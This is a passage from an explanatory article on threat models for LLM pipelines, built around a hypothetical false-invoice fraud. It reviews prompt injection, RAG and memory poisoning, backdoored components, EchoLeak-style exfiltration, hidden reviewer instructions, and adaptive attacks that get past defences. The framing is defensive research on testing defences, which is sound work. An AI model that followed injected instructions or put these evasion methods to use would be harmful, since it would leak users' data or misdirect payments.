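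That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who knows about Progent could still use the standard attack, so V(C) is at least 4.2%. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to check that their adaptive attack does better than any other, but this one did worse on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the malicious request so that Progent would allow it probably also made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried only one handwritten attack and no white-box attack. Progent also cut the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers' company builds tools of this kind, but they openly acknowledge these limits.

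Systems such as CaMeL support a stronger argument because they plan the agent's actions from the user's request before reading any untrusted data. If the plan doesn't depend on the data, injected text can't add a new action to it, however the attacker words it. This reasoning covers a whole class of attacks, which testing can't do. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues cite a result in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with no successful injections, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

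CaMeL's guarantee excludes attacks that only change the text of an answer, so a false Harlow invoice could still lead the assistant to give the clerk the wrong account number. CaMeL can also leak information indirectly, for example when a secret determines whether the program fails. Such systems are also unsuited to many useful tasks, because the right action depends on what a document contains.

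A test can also record no successful attacks partly because of how researchers define success. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attempts to extract secrets from a system prompt when a filter blocked any reply that contained text from the prompt. But the researchers counted a leak only if a reply contained the exact secret, the bot's name or a passage copied from the prompt. A reply that spelled the secret backwards could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells AI testing.

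Their results for the other defences are more informative because they show how a short test can mislead. After 25 rounds of ten attacks each, none of five defences that relied on the model had leaked all the secrets. When the attacks continued, all five did, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. The attacker made almost no progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, so a developer watching the scores would have had little warning.

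### When a white-box test is too weak

V can't be lower for a white-box attacker than for a black-box one, but a particular white-box attack can do worse than a black-box attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested both kinds on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. GCG, the white-box gradient method that failed in the BadSKP study, succeeded 24.1% of the time. A black-box method, in which GPT-5 wrote and revised the attacks, succeeded 45.2% of the time.

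Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG being unstable when run with a reasonable amount of computing power. Text is harder to optimise than an image because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. A paper that tests a defence only with GCG may therefore have used a weak attacker, even if the test is white-box. The attacks that Hofer and colleagues tuned on small open models also failed to transfer to GPT-5, so success against a small open model is a poor guide to the risk for a large closed one.

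Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons and not because the defence works:

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- Random guessing finds successes that the gradient method missed.
- Giving the attacker a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attacker with no limit on how much to change the input still fails sometimes.

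The last sign needs care with agents, because an agent may be unable to do what the attacker wants. In one group of tasks, Narisetty and colleagues' small model could carry out only three of the six malicious requests even when asked directly. Researchers should therefore first measure how many malicious requests the agent can carry out when asked directly, since this limits how high the ASR can go.

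Carlini and colleagues also suggest running the attack on a similar system without the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended system is no evidence that the defence works. This check would have exposed the problem with using AgentDojo's fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini.

### When the attacker is too strong

Researchers can also make the attacker so strong that the result is useless. An attacker with no limits could change the model's weights directly or rewrite the firm's list of approved accounts. V(C) would then be 1 for every system, and researchers couldn't use the test to tell a good defence from a bad one. "Worst case" therefore has to mean the worst case within stated limits. Carlini and colleagues regard those limits as part of the defence.

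For the same reason, they say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated limits. Suppose a vendor claims that its filter stops poisoned documents as long as every component is clean. A tester who gets a false account number past the filter by installing an altered embedding model has not disproved the claim. The result may still matter a great deal to the Harlow firm, which needs to know whether anyone could install such a model and what else it must buy or check to prevent that.

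## Do real attackers have this knowledge and access?

An outsider can often get a complete copy of one part of an LLM pipeline, because many firms build on models that anyone can download. Learning as much about a closed part is much harder, and attacks tuned on one model often fail on another. In the 2025 and 2026 incidents described below, the attackers worked without such knowledge, either writing plain instructions or hiding ordinary malicious code in software that people installed.

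### A public component inside Gmail

Gmail provides a well-documented example of an outsider with real white-box knowledge. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a small neural network that helps Gmail identify an attachment's type so that it can send the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, Gmail sends it to a scanner that isn't designed to find PDF malware.

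Google had published Magika's weights. The researchers suspected that Gmail ran the same version, and confirmed it by sending test files. They then used a form of GCG, the gradient method from the BadSKP comparison, to choose which bytes to change, and edited only parts that don't affect how the file works, such as comments. Across seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time.

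In a final test, they sent an altered malicious PDF from one Gmail account to another that they controlled, and Gmail delivered it. Besides using white-box knowledge of Magika, they had to choose a PDF that popular antivirus programs missed, get past an older file-type check and remove the ".pdf" extension. The missing extension could put off a recipient, though Ubuntu 22 still opened the file correctly.

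Nasr and colleagues also measured how much Google would have gained by keeping the weights secret. They trained a new copy of Magika from a different random starting point and tuned the attack on that copy. The attack then fooled the original 35% of the time with ten bytes changed. An attacker who trained several copies and looked for changes that fooled all of them came close to the white-box result. Hiding which parts of each file the network reads didn't help enough either, because an attacker could work out those parts by training many variants or sending probe files.

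A defence with a secret key worked better. Software uses the key to scramble a file's bytes, with one round of the AES cipher, before the network reads them. An attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has adopted this defence in Gmail. The network learns to read files scrambled with one particular key, so replacing a leaked key would presumably mean retraining the network. The researchers also warn that an attacker who has the key and weights, or who can query the live system many times, could still get through.

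### Learning about a closed model by querying it

Researchers have recovered parts of closed models through the application programming interface (API) that customers' software uses to access them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer is a small part of the network, and OpenAI changed its API in response to the attack.

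An attacker can also copy a model by training a substitute to imitate its answers, but this usually takes many queries. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared 40 papers on copying models with a survey of 271 people who build AI systems. The attacks in 35 of those papers needed at least 100 queries. Among the practitioners, 36.5% said that outsiders couldn't query their model at all, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about another 16% set no limit.

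A firm's own limits give little protection if it uses a model that a provider sells to everyone. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, attacked text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI embedding model available only through an API. They tried to make ten planted passages appear in any search about Harry Potter. A program randomly changed a string of words at the end of each passage, requested the new vector from OpenAI, and looked for changes that brought it closer to the average vector of 61 sample queries.

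They planted the passages in a store of 8 million and tested 62 other queries about Harry Potter. For both the OpenAI model and E5, an open model they attacked using its gradients, at least one planted passage reached the top ten for 72% to 76% of queries. The two models may not be equally easy to attack, so this comparison doesn't measure exactly how much gradients help. But the attacker didn't need the OpenAI model's weights to get the passages retrieved.

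If the Harlow firm used the same embedding model, a fraudster could tune an invoice through their own OpenAI account, and the tuning would not show up in the firm's logs. The fraudster would still need to know which model the firm used and get the invoice into its files. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested only retrieval, so they didn't measure how often a language model would rely on the planted text.

Gradients may also matter less than the term "white-box" suggests. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods for jailbreaks and found that one that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. That method still had access to the model's probabilities for possible next words, which many providers don't fully reveal.

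### Practising on a different model

An attacker who can't query the victim's model can tune an attack on another one and hope it transfers. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested this on eight retrievers in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026). They used a gradient method called HotFlip to tune 50 documents, each 50 tokens long, against a set of training questions, and added them to stores that held millions of documents. The attack counted as a success on a new question if at least one of the 50 reached the top 20 results.

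| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, white-box | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3, white-box | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq, white-box | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER, white-box | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed, white-box | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3, white-box | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR, white-box | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
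| Any of the eight, documents tuned on another | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Contriever is so vulnerable partly because of how it scores documents. It uses the dot product

q · d = ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos(q, d)

where q and d are the vectors of the question and the document. An attacker can raise this score by making ‖d‖, the length of the document's vector, very large, even if the document isn't especially relevant. A measure that uses only the cosine doesn't have this weakness. A white-box result on Contriever is therefore a poor guide to the risk for newer retrievers, even for an attacker who has their weights.

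The zeros for GTE are lower bounds on what a white-box attacker could do, and probably weak ones, because HotFlip came last by a wide margin in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of search methods. The low transfer rates also come from a simple test, in which the attacker reused documents tuned on one retriever without training a substitute to imitate the victim. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues left out substitutes because good ones take a lot of resources to train and a poor one would make the victim look safer than it is.

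An attacker who knows the question, as in PoisonedRAG, may not need transfer. The tuned documents in this study had to rank highly for questions the attacker had never seen, which is harder.

Transfer worked somewhat better for an attacker who wanted to hide a document. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added ten tokens to documents so that retrievers would stop finding them. The attacker knew nothing about the victim's retriever, the users' questions or the other documents, and tuned the tokens on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model. On average across four subjects, the share of correct documents that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 retriever put in its top 25 fell from 35.8% to 28.5%. The share fell from 34.2% to 31.3% for another retriever, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, and hardly changed for a newer Qwen3 retriever.

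The victim from the same family as the attacker's practice model had the biggest average loss. Promoting a document was much harder than hiding one. When Li, Cao and colleagues reversed the method to promote an unrelated document, the share of questions for which that document reached the top 50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%. Hiding genuine Harlow invoices could help a fraudster, but it would require editing them, which someone who can only send in new files couldn't do. An editor of a shared wiki could hide a page this way.

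Even two models from one family can be too different. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) attacks speculative decoding, a common way to make language models faster. A small "drafter" guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the guesses together. The attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a document so that the main model rejects more guesses and has to run more often per token of the answer, 3.2 times as often in the strongest case.

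One version of the attack works mostly by changing what the main model writes. Suffixes tuned on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model and used on the 7-billion-parameter one, or the reverse, had only 12% to 43% of the effect of suffixes tuned on the victim model. But the suffixes often still worked when only the drafter changed. On maths problems, suffixes tuned with one drafter did more damage to six other decoding methods than suffixes tuned for those methods did.

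A second version, which acts more on the drafter, showed the opposite pattern. It transferred well to another main model that used the same drafter, but poorly to other drafters. An attacker may therefore need accurate knowledge of only one component. Jones and colleagues conclude that their attacks are plausible against applications that use popular open-weight models, but unlikely to work against those that use closed or unknown models.

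### Have researchers imagined the wrong attacker?

Some security researchers object that the attackers assumed in academic papers are unlike any that real systems face. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made this case about image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They cited 70 papers that treated resistance to small image changes as a form of security, and argued that such papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific threat.

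One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. Real pirates do this by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers don't mind, so the pirates have no reason to limit themselves to changes that nobody can see, and a defence against such changes wouldn't stop them.

Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who gives security as the reason for studying a set of rules to provide at least one convincing example of a system and attacker that fit those rules. The Harlow fraud easily meets this requirement because firms receive invoices from outsiders every day. The BadSKP attacker is harder to match to a real case. A deployed system would have to let an outsider attach 15 nodes to one entry in its graph, and it would have to pass all 15 to the model. The attacker would also need the weights of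 the system's soft-prompt module.

Carlini and colleagues reply that stopping an expected attacker is only one reason to study robustness. Another is to measure progress, since a model may beat people on ordinary inputs, yet an adversary can often reduce its accuracy below that of the least informed person. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons besides security, but want researchers to state theirs. BadSKP was a security analysis, so it is fair to ask where its attacker might exist.

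Apruzzese and colleagues state the objection in the title of their 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a collaboration between industry and universities. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify any attacker who used gradients against a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the 2022 paper in making the same point about intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic. Outsiders normally can't see or query these models, or alter one feature of the traffic without affecting others. The practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

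Much of that argument doesn't apply to LLM pipelines, because they take in documents from strangers by design, almost any text is a valid document, and many pipeline components are public. A lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a victim who finds a strange document may not be able to tell how its author produced it.

Nasr and colleagues offer a better explanation for the lack of cases, which is that attackers usually have an easier option. Gmail was an exception because disguising malware from a specialised scanner is slow, while misdirecting the file took a few bytes. For the Harlow fraud, the easy option is an ordinary false invoice. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that fraudsters will tune invoices with gradients, but not that they will send false ones.

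### What practitioners said about access

Grosse and colleagues measured the gap between research and practice in a survey from April to July 2023, asking who could reach each system's data, model and outputs. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attacker would need. Another 34.6% let outsiders send inputs but not see the model. For 4.7%, outsiders could both reach the training data and send inputs later, which a backdoor attack through the data requires.

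Researchers also tended to assume that attackers control too much of the training data. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training examples. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, though each of the six kinds of attack they examined was possible against some respondents' systems.

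The 4.1% figure probably understates what outsiders know about today's pipelines. The question was about access to the respondent's own model, but 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned a model from a third party. If that model is public, an outsider can get the original weights even when the firm keeps its fine-tuned version private. This reliance on models built by others also makes the trojaned setting more plausible.

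The survey's respondents are also a poor sample of current LLM users. Grosse and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts and social media, and left out people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT. About a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the main questions about access.

### When is protection worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn the objection into a calculation. Suppose a model has accuracy A, a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust version treats attacks like any other input but loses z in accuracy. If every error costs the same, the two versions have equal expected costs when

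(1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + z

which simplifies to z = Ap. With 95% accuracy and one attack per 100 inputs, a firm should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. With one attack per 10,000 inputs, the limit is about 0.01 points, before counting the expense of building the robust model.

Raff and colleagues recognise that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs r times as much, the same reasoning gives

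z = Apr / (1 − p + pr)

When r is 100, one attack per 10,000 inputs justifies a loss of about 0.94 points, nearly as much as one attack per 100 inputs did before. A firm that might send a large payment to a criminal should therefore tolerate more inconvenience than one whose chatbot might recommend the wrong film.

Even so, some defences are hard to justify, such as the PIGuard detector, which cut one agent's completion of ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. Under this model, even a perfect defence would be worth that loss only if nearly one request in 100 were an attack that did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary failure. Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model where possible. The Harlow firm, for example, could check account numbers against a confirmed list, which wouldn't make the assistant less accurate.

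### Attackers without clear limits

The realism debate changed when researchers moved from images to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the image problems had clear rules. For example, an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. An attacker on a language model can usually write anything, and may also be able to fine-tune the model. Success often means getting a "harmful" answer, and nobody has defined "harmful" exactly.

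Gilmer and colleagues complained that attackers were given precise limits that no real attacker would respect. Rando and colleagues describe almost the opposite problem, in which attackers have realistic freedom but no limits that would make results comparable. They point out that under a loose definition, "please repeat" followed by harmful text would count as a successful attack, though it reveals no new weakness. Researchers often use another language model to judge success, and that judge can be wrong or vulnerable to attack. Providers also update closed models without notice, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system.

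These problems are smaller when the attacker has a specific goal. For example, the Harlow assistant either gives the fraudster's account number or it doesn't. The tester still has to limit how many invoices the fraudster can send, and Gilmer and colleagues' objection would apply again if that limit were made up. Records of real attacks are the best basis for choosing the limit.

### Incidents that involved only data

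In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then send the information out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

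EchoLeak is a frozen attack because it leaves every component unchanged, and it needed no access to weights or gradients. Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's filter by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human reader. They also had to know in detail which links and images Copilot would allow, which they could learn by studying the product from outside. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak shows that an outsider could have carried out the attack, but no one is known to have used it maliciously.

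People with something to gain have also planted instructions. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden messages in 17 research papers on the preprint server arXiv, from authors at 14 institutions. The authors had used white or tiny text to instruct AI systems to review the paper favourably. They couldn't know which model a reviewer might use, so they were black-box attackers with one document each. Nikkei's count doesn't show how many reviews the messages changed.

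The attackers in both cases resemble the bookkeeper with one false invoice more than the BadSKP attacker. Somebody also noticed both cases. A carefully worded false fact, like those in the MIRAGE experiments, would be much harder to find in a search for hidden messages because it contains no instruction to an AI system.

### Incidents that involved components

Attackers have put malicious components on public sites many times. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. Loading either model's file ran code that connected the victim's computer to the attacker's. Hugging Face's scanner failed to detect the code because the attacker had compressed the files in an unusual way.

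The attack in that case was in the code and did not depend on the weights. A victim who loaded the model would have lost control of the computer even without prompting the model.

Agent tools and add-ons have had similar problems. In September 2025 the company Koi Security found that postmark-mcp, a package that let AI agents send email, was secretly copying every message to its publisher. Earlier versions had been harmless, so a firm that tested one of them and then updated automatically would have had no warning. In early 2026 Koi Security checked 2,857 add-ons for the OpenClaw agent system and found that 341 (about 12%) were malicious. Many came with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords.

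All of these attackers controlled a component before the victim adopted it, so they belong in the trojaned setting. None of them trained a hidden behaviour into a model's weights, though SilentCall and DisarmRAG did this in the laboratory. The incidents show that people will install a stranger's component, which is the access a weight backdoor needs, but not that criminals have used that access to plant one.

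This has two plausible explanations. One is that attackers may have had no reason to train a backdoor, because malicious code is easier to write and works immediately. The other is that backdoors are harder to find, since an investigator can read code, but a backdoor in the weights may do nothing until the trigger appears. If sites and firms accepted only file formats that can't run code, attackers would have more reason to use the weights, and the first explanation would be less reassuring.

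### Cheaper expertise

AI agents make some of the strong attacker's resources easier to get. Ben-Tov and Sharif packaged more than 40 known attack recipes so that each runs with a few lines of code, and they cite work in which agents themselves search for better attack methods. An agent with such tools could plausibly train substitute models, tune a document and rewrite it after each failure, which used to require a specialist.

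In late-2026 experiments, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues needed only one agent, steered by a researcher, for their attacks on system prompts. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, only the newest attacking model broke Gemini 4 Argon. These results suggest that an attacker's ability can improve just because a better model has come out, so a defence that passed a test in spring may face a stronger attacker by winter.

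Lower costs also widen the range of targets. An attack is worth trying, in purely financial terms, when

sG > c

where s is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost. Suppose a tuned invoice works 60% of the time. If preparing it takes $5,000 of an expert's time, the fraud pays only if it brings in more than about $8,300. If an agent can do the work for $50, the threshold is about $83. These figures are invented, but they show how a firm that was once too small to interest a skilled attacker could become worth attacking.

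Agents don't change who can write to the firm's files, and they can't simply download a closed model's weights. Kurakin and colleagues' agents relied on repeated queries to the target. A fraudster could practise on a copy of the pipeline built from the same commercial models, but would have to guess the firm's prompt, filters and other documents. The attacker that agents make most realistic therefore knows the common parts well and has ordinary access to the data.

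Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of known software flaws of all kinds, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in Clubic's *Twice as Many Security Flaws Recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). That share had stayed about the same even though the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the 2025 total. VulnCheck attributed most of the rise to AI.

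That low share is a good reason not to treat every successful laboratory attack as an imminent threat. But 1.4% of 100,000 is still 1,400 flaws, and if the total doubles while the share stays the same, so does the number that attackers exploit. Criminals can also use one flaw against thousands of firms, so the share doesn't measure a particular firm's chance of being attacked. It is even less relevant to the Harlow fraud, because an assistant that accepts a false invoice doesn't need to have a recorded software flaw.

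## How should a threat model for an LLM pipeline be written?

A threat model should contain enough detail for a second tester to set up the same attack on the same system. An analyst can write one in six steps:

1. Name the asset to protect and the harm to avoid.
2. List every component and every source of data.
3. For each one, mark whether the attacker can read it, query it or write to it.
4. Fix the attacker's budget and timing.
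5. State what the defender controls and knows.
6. State which attackers the resulting claim covers.

Suppose the Harlow firm moves its suppliers' details into an internal wiki. Every supplier can log in to read the wiki and add pages, but only finance staff can edit existing pages. The assistant finds pages with an embedding model that anyone can download, and a closed language model writes the answers. A filter removes pages that contain instructions to an AI system.

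### The harm and the list of parts

The asset is the accuracy of the account numbers that the assistant gives to staff. The firm should define the harm as an event that a tester can check, because "misuse of the assistant" is too vague to test for. The attacker succeeds if the assistant answers a question about a supplier's account with a number that isn't on a list that finance staff have confirmed by telephone and keep outside the wiki.

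*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) is similarly specific about the attacker of an agent that schedules machine maintenance. The attacker wants the agent to skip work that a machine needs or order work that it doesn't. The threat model excludes data theft but not attacks on availability, because the defence refers suspicious cases to a person, and an attacker who can't change a decision could still overwhelm the staff with referrals. The Harlow firm would have the same problem if its filter sent doubtful pages to a clerk for review.

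Published catalogues can help an analyst list the components and data sources. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) is a catalogue built from 43 publications that links each part of a RAG system to known attacks, weaknesses and risks. Most of its threats enter when the system takes in documents, and its coverage of output integrity has gaps, so it may be least helpful for the Harlow firm's main worry. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) includes two entry points that are easy to forget. An attacker could impersonate the cloud provider's server, or submit false user feedback that a developer later uses for retraining.

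### What each attacker can reach

The firm is worried about a wiki editor, the supplier of the embedding model and an insider. "Insider" could mean almost anyone on the payroll. Here it means a finance clerk who can edit the wiki but has no access to the server or the confirmed list. An engineer who could replace components would need a separate column in this table:

| Part | Wiki editor | Supplier of the embedding model | Insider (finance clerk) |
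|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Reads it and adds pages | No access | Reads and edits every page |
| Embedding model | Reads the weights | Writes the weights before the firm downloads them | Reads the weights |
| Search code, prompt template and filter | No access | No access | No access |
| Closed language model | Queries it through a personal account | Queries it through a company account | Queries it through a personal account |
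| The firm's assistant | No access | No access | Queries it |

In the table, the wiki editor is assumed to know which embedding model the firm uses. This assumption is sensible under Kerckhoffs's principle, and because the model is public, the editor also has its weights. Calling this attacker "grey-box" would be correct, but a tester wouldn't know from that label which weights to use.

Each attacker's budget should come from how the system works. If someone at the firm reviews any account that adds more than five pages a week, a tester could allow the wiki editor five pages and a week for the clerk to ask the question. The tester could also allow the editor 1,000 trial questions on a home-made copy of the assistant. The embedding supplier gets one release, or one per update if the firm installs updates automatically. The insider gets one edit to one record.

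The defender's limits also matter, because a defence the firm can't install is no use to it. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) states that its defender can't retrain the retriever or the language model and can make only light changes to the document store. Its defence therefore sits between the retriever and the language model and removes suspicious documents. The Harlow firm can't retrain its closed language model either, but it can choose another embedding model, review wiki edits and check answers against its confirmed list.

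With these details settled, the analyst can decide how to test for each attacker:

| Attacker | Setting | Tests to run | Defences that don't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki editor | Frozen | Add up to five false pages, tuned on the embedding model and worded to pass the filter; try several kinds of attack | Checking the model file's hash; scanning the weights for triggers |
| Supplier of the embedding model | Trojaned | Ask about every supplier by name, and compare the pages found with those that an unrelated embedding model finds | Reviewing wiki edits; filtering out hidden instructions; checking the file against the supplier's own hash |
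| Insider (finance clerk) | Frozen | Change digits in a genuine record and see whether anything raises an alarm | Restricting suppliers' logins; looking for pages with unusual vectors; checking the model file's hash |

The test for the embedding supplier would find a backdoor triggered by a company's name, but could miss one triggered by an odd phrase. The insider is hard to catch because changing one figure barely changes a document's vector. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, RAGShield, in which an insider changes one figure in a genuine document, such as a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The vectors of the old and new versions had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so a detector that compares vectors would almost certainly miss a changed digit in Harlow's record.

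Checking answers against the confirmed list works against all three attackers, since none of them can write to it. The threat model should therefore state that the firm trusts the list.

The analyst should also consider attackers who combine two kinds of access. For example, the embedding supplier could obtain a wiki login, then manipulate the search and plant the page it finds. The attacker in Dai and colleagues' DisarmRAG had both kinds of access and did far better than attackers who could only plant documents. Testing the wiki editor and the supplier separately would not reveal this.

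### When the tested attacker is weaker than the stated one

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) give a reason for their assumptions about what the attacker knows. They studied an email assistant with long-term memory. The attacker sends one email that gets the assistant to save a hidden instruction. When the user later mentions something sensitive, such as their taxes, the assistant emails the details to the attacker.

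This attacker knows the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, but not the model's weights. Das and colleagues leave out the weights because the models are proprietary, and include the rest because an attacker could build a copy of a public product and practise on it. They also say what the attacker can't do, such as write to the memory directly or forge an email from the user.

Their experiments match that description. A program tries up to 320 versions of the email on a practice copy, and the researchers then test the best one on new cases. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack on an undefended assistant running Gemini 3.1 Pro still worked 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of memory.

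Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, specify even more thoroughly what their attacker can't do. Their defence signs each memory entry, records which earlier entries influenced it, and blocks sensitive actions that trace back to an untrusted source. They state that the attacker can't alter the host software, read the signing keys or change the language model's weights. This makes it clear that the defence isn't claimed to work against a trojaned model.

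But Ouyang and Hou also describe the attacker as knowing the whole design, while their main tests use a fixed set of attacks. The defence stopped all of those. In a separate section they try three strategies that use knowledge of the design, and each can get past the default settings. One of them passes the malicious content through several summaries. The "untrusted" label survives only if the recorded influence at every step k is above a threshold τ:

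wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1) > τ

With τ at 0.3, the label survives one summary but not five, because w₅ is about 0.22. Stricter settings stopped all three strategies, though one also blocked a legitimate action the user asked for. Ouyang and Hou report all this, but someone who read only the threat model and the main results would think the defence had held against a much stronger attacker than it did.

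Mohanty and colleagues test an attacker much like the Harlow wiki editor, who can add documents to a shared store but knows nothing about the retriever. They also define a white-box attacker who has the embedding model, but they don't test this attacker because their black-box attacker needs far less access. The untested case is realistic, though, because their retriever uses all-mpnet-base-v2, a public model that an attacker could download knowing only its name.

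Bin Munir and colleagues define four levels of attacker by what each knows about their defence:

- Level 0 doesn't know that the defence exists.
- Level 1 knows how it works in general, but not its settings.
- Level 2 also knows which second embedding model the defence uses to check documents.
- Level 3 knows everything, including the thresholds.

They tested only the first two levels and call this the most important remaining limitation of their evaluation. The levels also don't cover what the attacker knows about the rest of the pipeline. At level 0, with the two filters they recommend as a default, the attack success rate on Natural Questions was 3% for a black-box attacker and 53% for one who had the retriever's weights. A threat model should therefore state the attacker's knowledge of the defence and of the pipeline separately.

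### Reporting several attackers, from weak to strong

Several of these studies tested the same defence against an attacker who didn't know about it and one who did:

| Defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker who adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| Arunkumar and colleagues: detector of unusual sensor readings | 0% | 50.4% |
| Arunkumar and colleagues: adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Arunkumar and colleagues: their own monitor | 0.6% | 4.6% |
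| Mohanty and colleagues: all three layers | 1% | 62% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues: default filters | 3% | 32% |

The first three rows give the share of sensor readings from healthy engines that the attacker could alter so that the agent would order urgent maintenance. The last two give the share of Natural Questions for which the attacker got a chosen false answer, so the two groups aren't comparable.

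Arunkumar and colleagues' monitor checks that an engine's predicted remaining life never rises and never falls faster than time passes, which limits how far an attacker can move the prediction in one step. The detector of unusual readings sets no such limit, and an attacker who knows its threshold can stay just inside it. Someone who saw only the middle column would still choose the detector.

Mohanty and colleagues' adaptive attacker needed no special skill. The first layer of their defence mostly looked for documents that repeated the user's question, so the attacker left the question out and added a plausible title. All 500 altered documents passed that layer. The full defence then did no better than none, with the attack succeeding 62% of the time against it and 56% of the time on an undefended system. The gap between the 1% and the 62% measures how much of a firm's protection depends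 on attackers not knowing how the defence works.

The timing of an attack can matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. The 4.6% for Arunkumar and colleagues' monitor applies to an attacker who strikes once. An attacker who makes a small change at every reading gradually shifts the history that the monitor compares new readings against, and can then cause false alarms on 63.8% of healthy readings.

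If a firm tests only the strongest attacker and every defence fails, it also can't tell which defences would stop a dishonest bookkeeper. The Harlow firm could test several versions of the wiki editor: one who writes an ordinary false page, one who tunes the page on the wrong embedding model, one who tunes it on the right one, and one who also knows the filter's rules. If the success rate jumped only for the last, the firm would know it was relying on the filter's rules staying secret.

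In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) offer a more systematic way to build such a series. They worked with image classifiers and varied whether the attacker's substitute matched the victim's classifier in source of training data, architecture and class balance, which gives 2³ = 8 cases. They point out that an attacker without full access can't tell which case applies. An analyst could build similar cases for a RAG system by varying whether the attacker's practice copy has the right embedding model, language model and filter.

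### Can the attacker test each part separately?

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) studies language models with one filter on the input and another on the output. It distinguishes attackers by how much of each part they can see, as most threat models do, and also by whether they can send requests to each part separately. In an intermediate case, the attacker can send requests only to the whole system but can tell which part blocked a request.

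An attacker who can test each filter in a pipeline separately may need far fewer attempts to get past them all. Suppose one wording in 100 gets past each of two filters, and the filters' results are independent. An attacker who learns only whether a text passed both needs about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can test each filter separately needs about 200, provided the successful wordings still work when combined.

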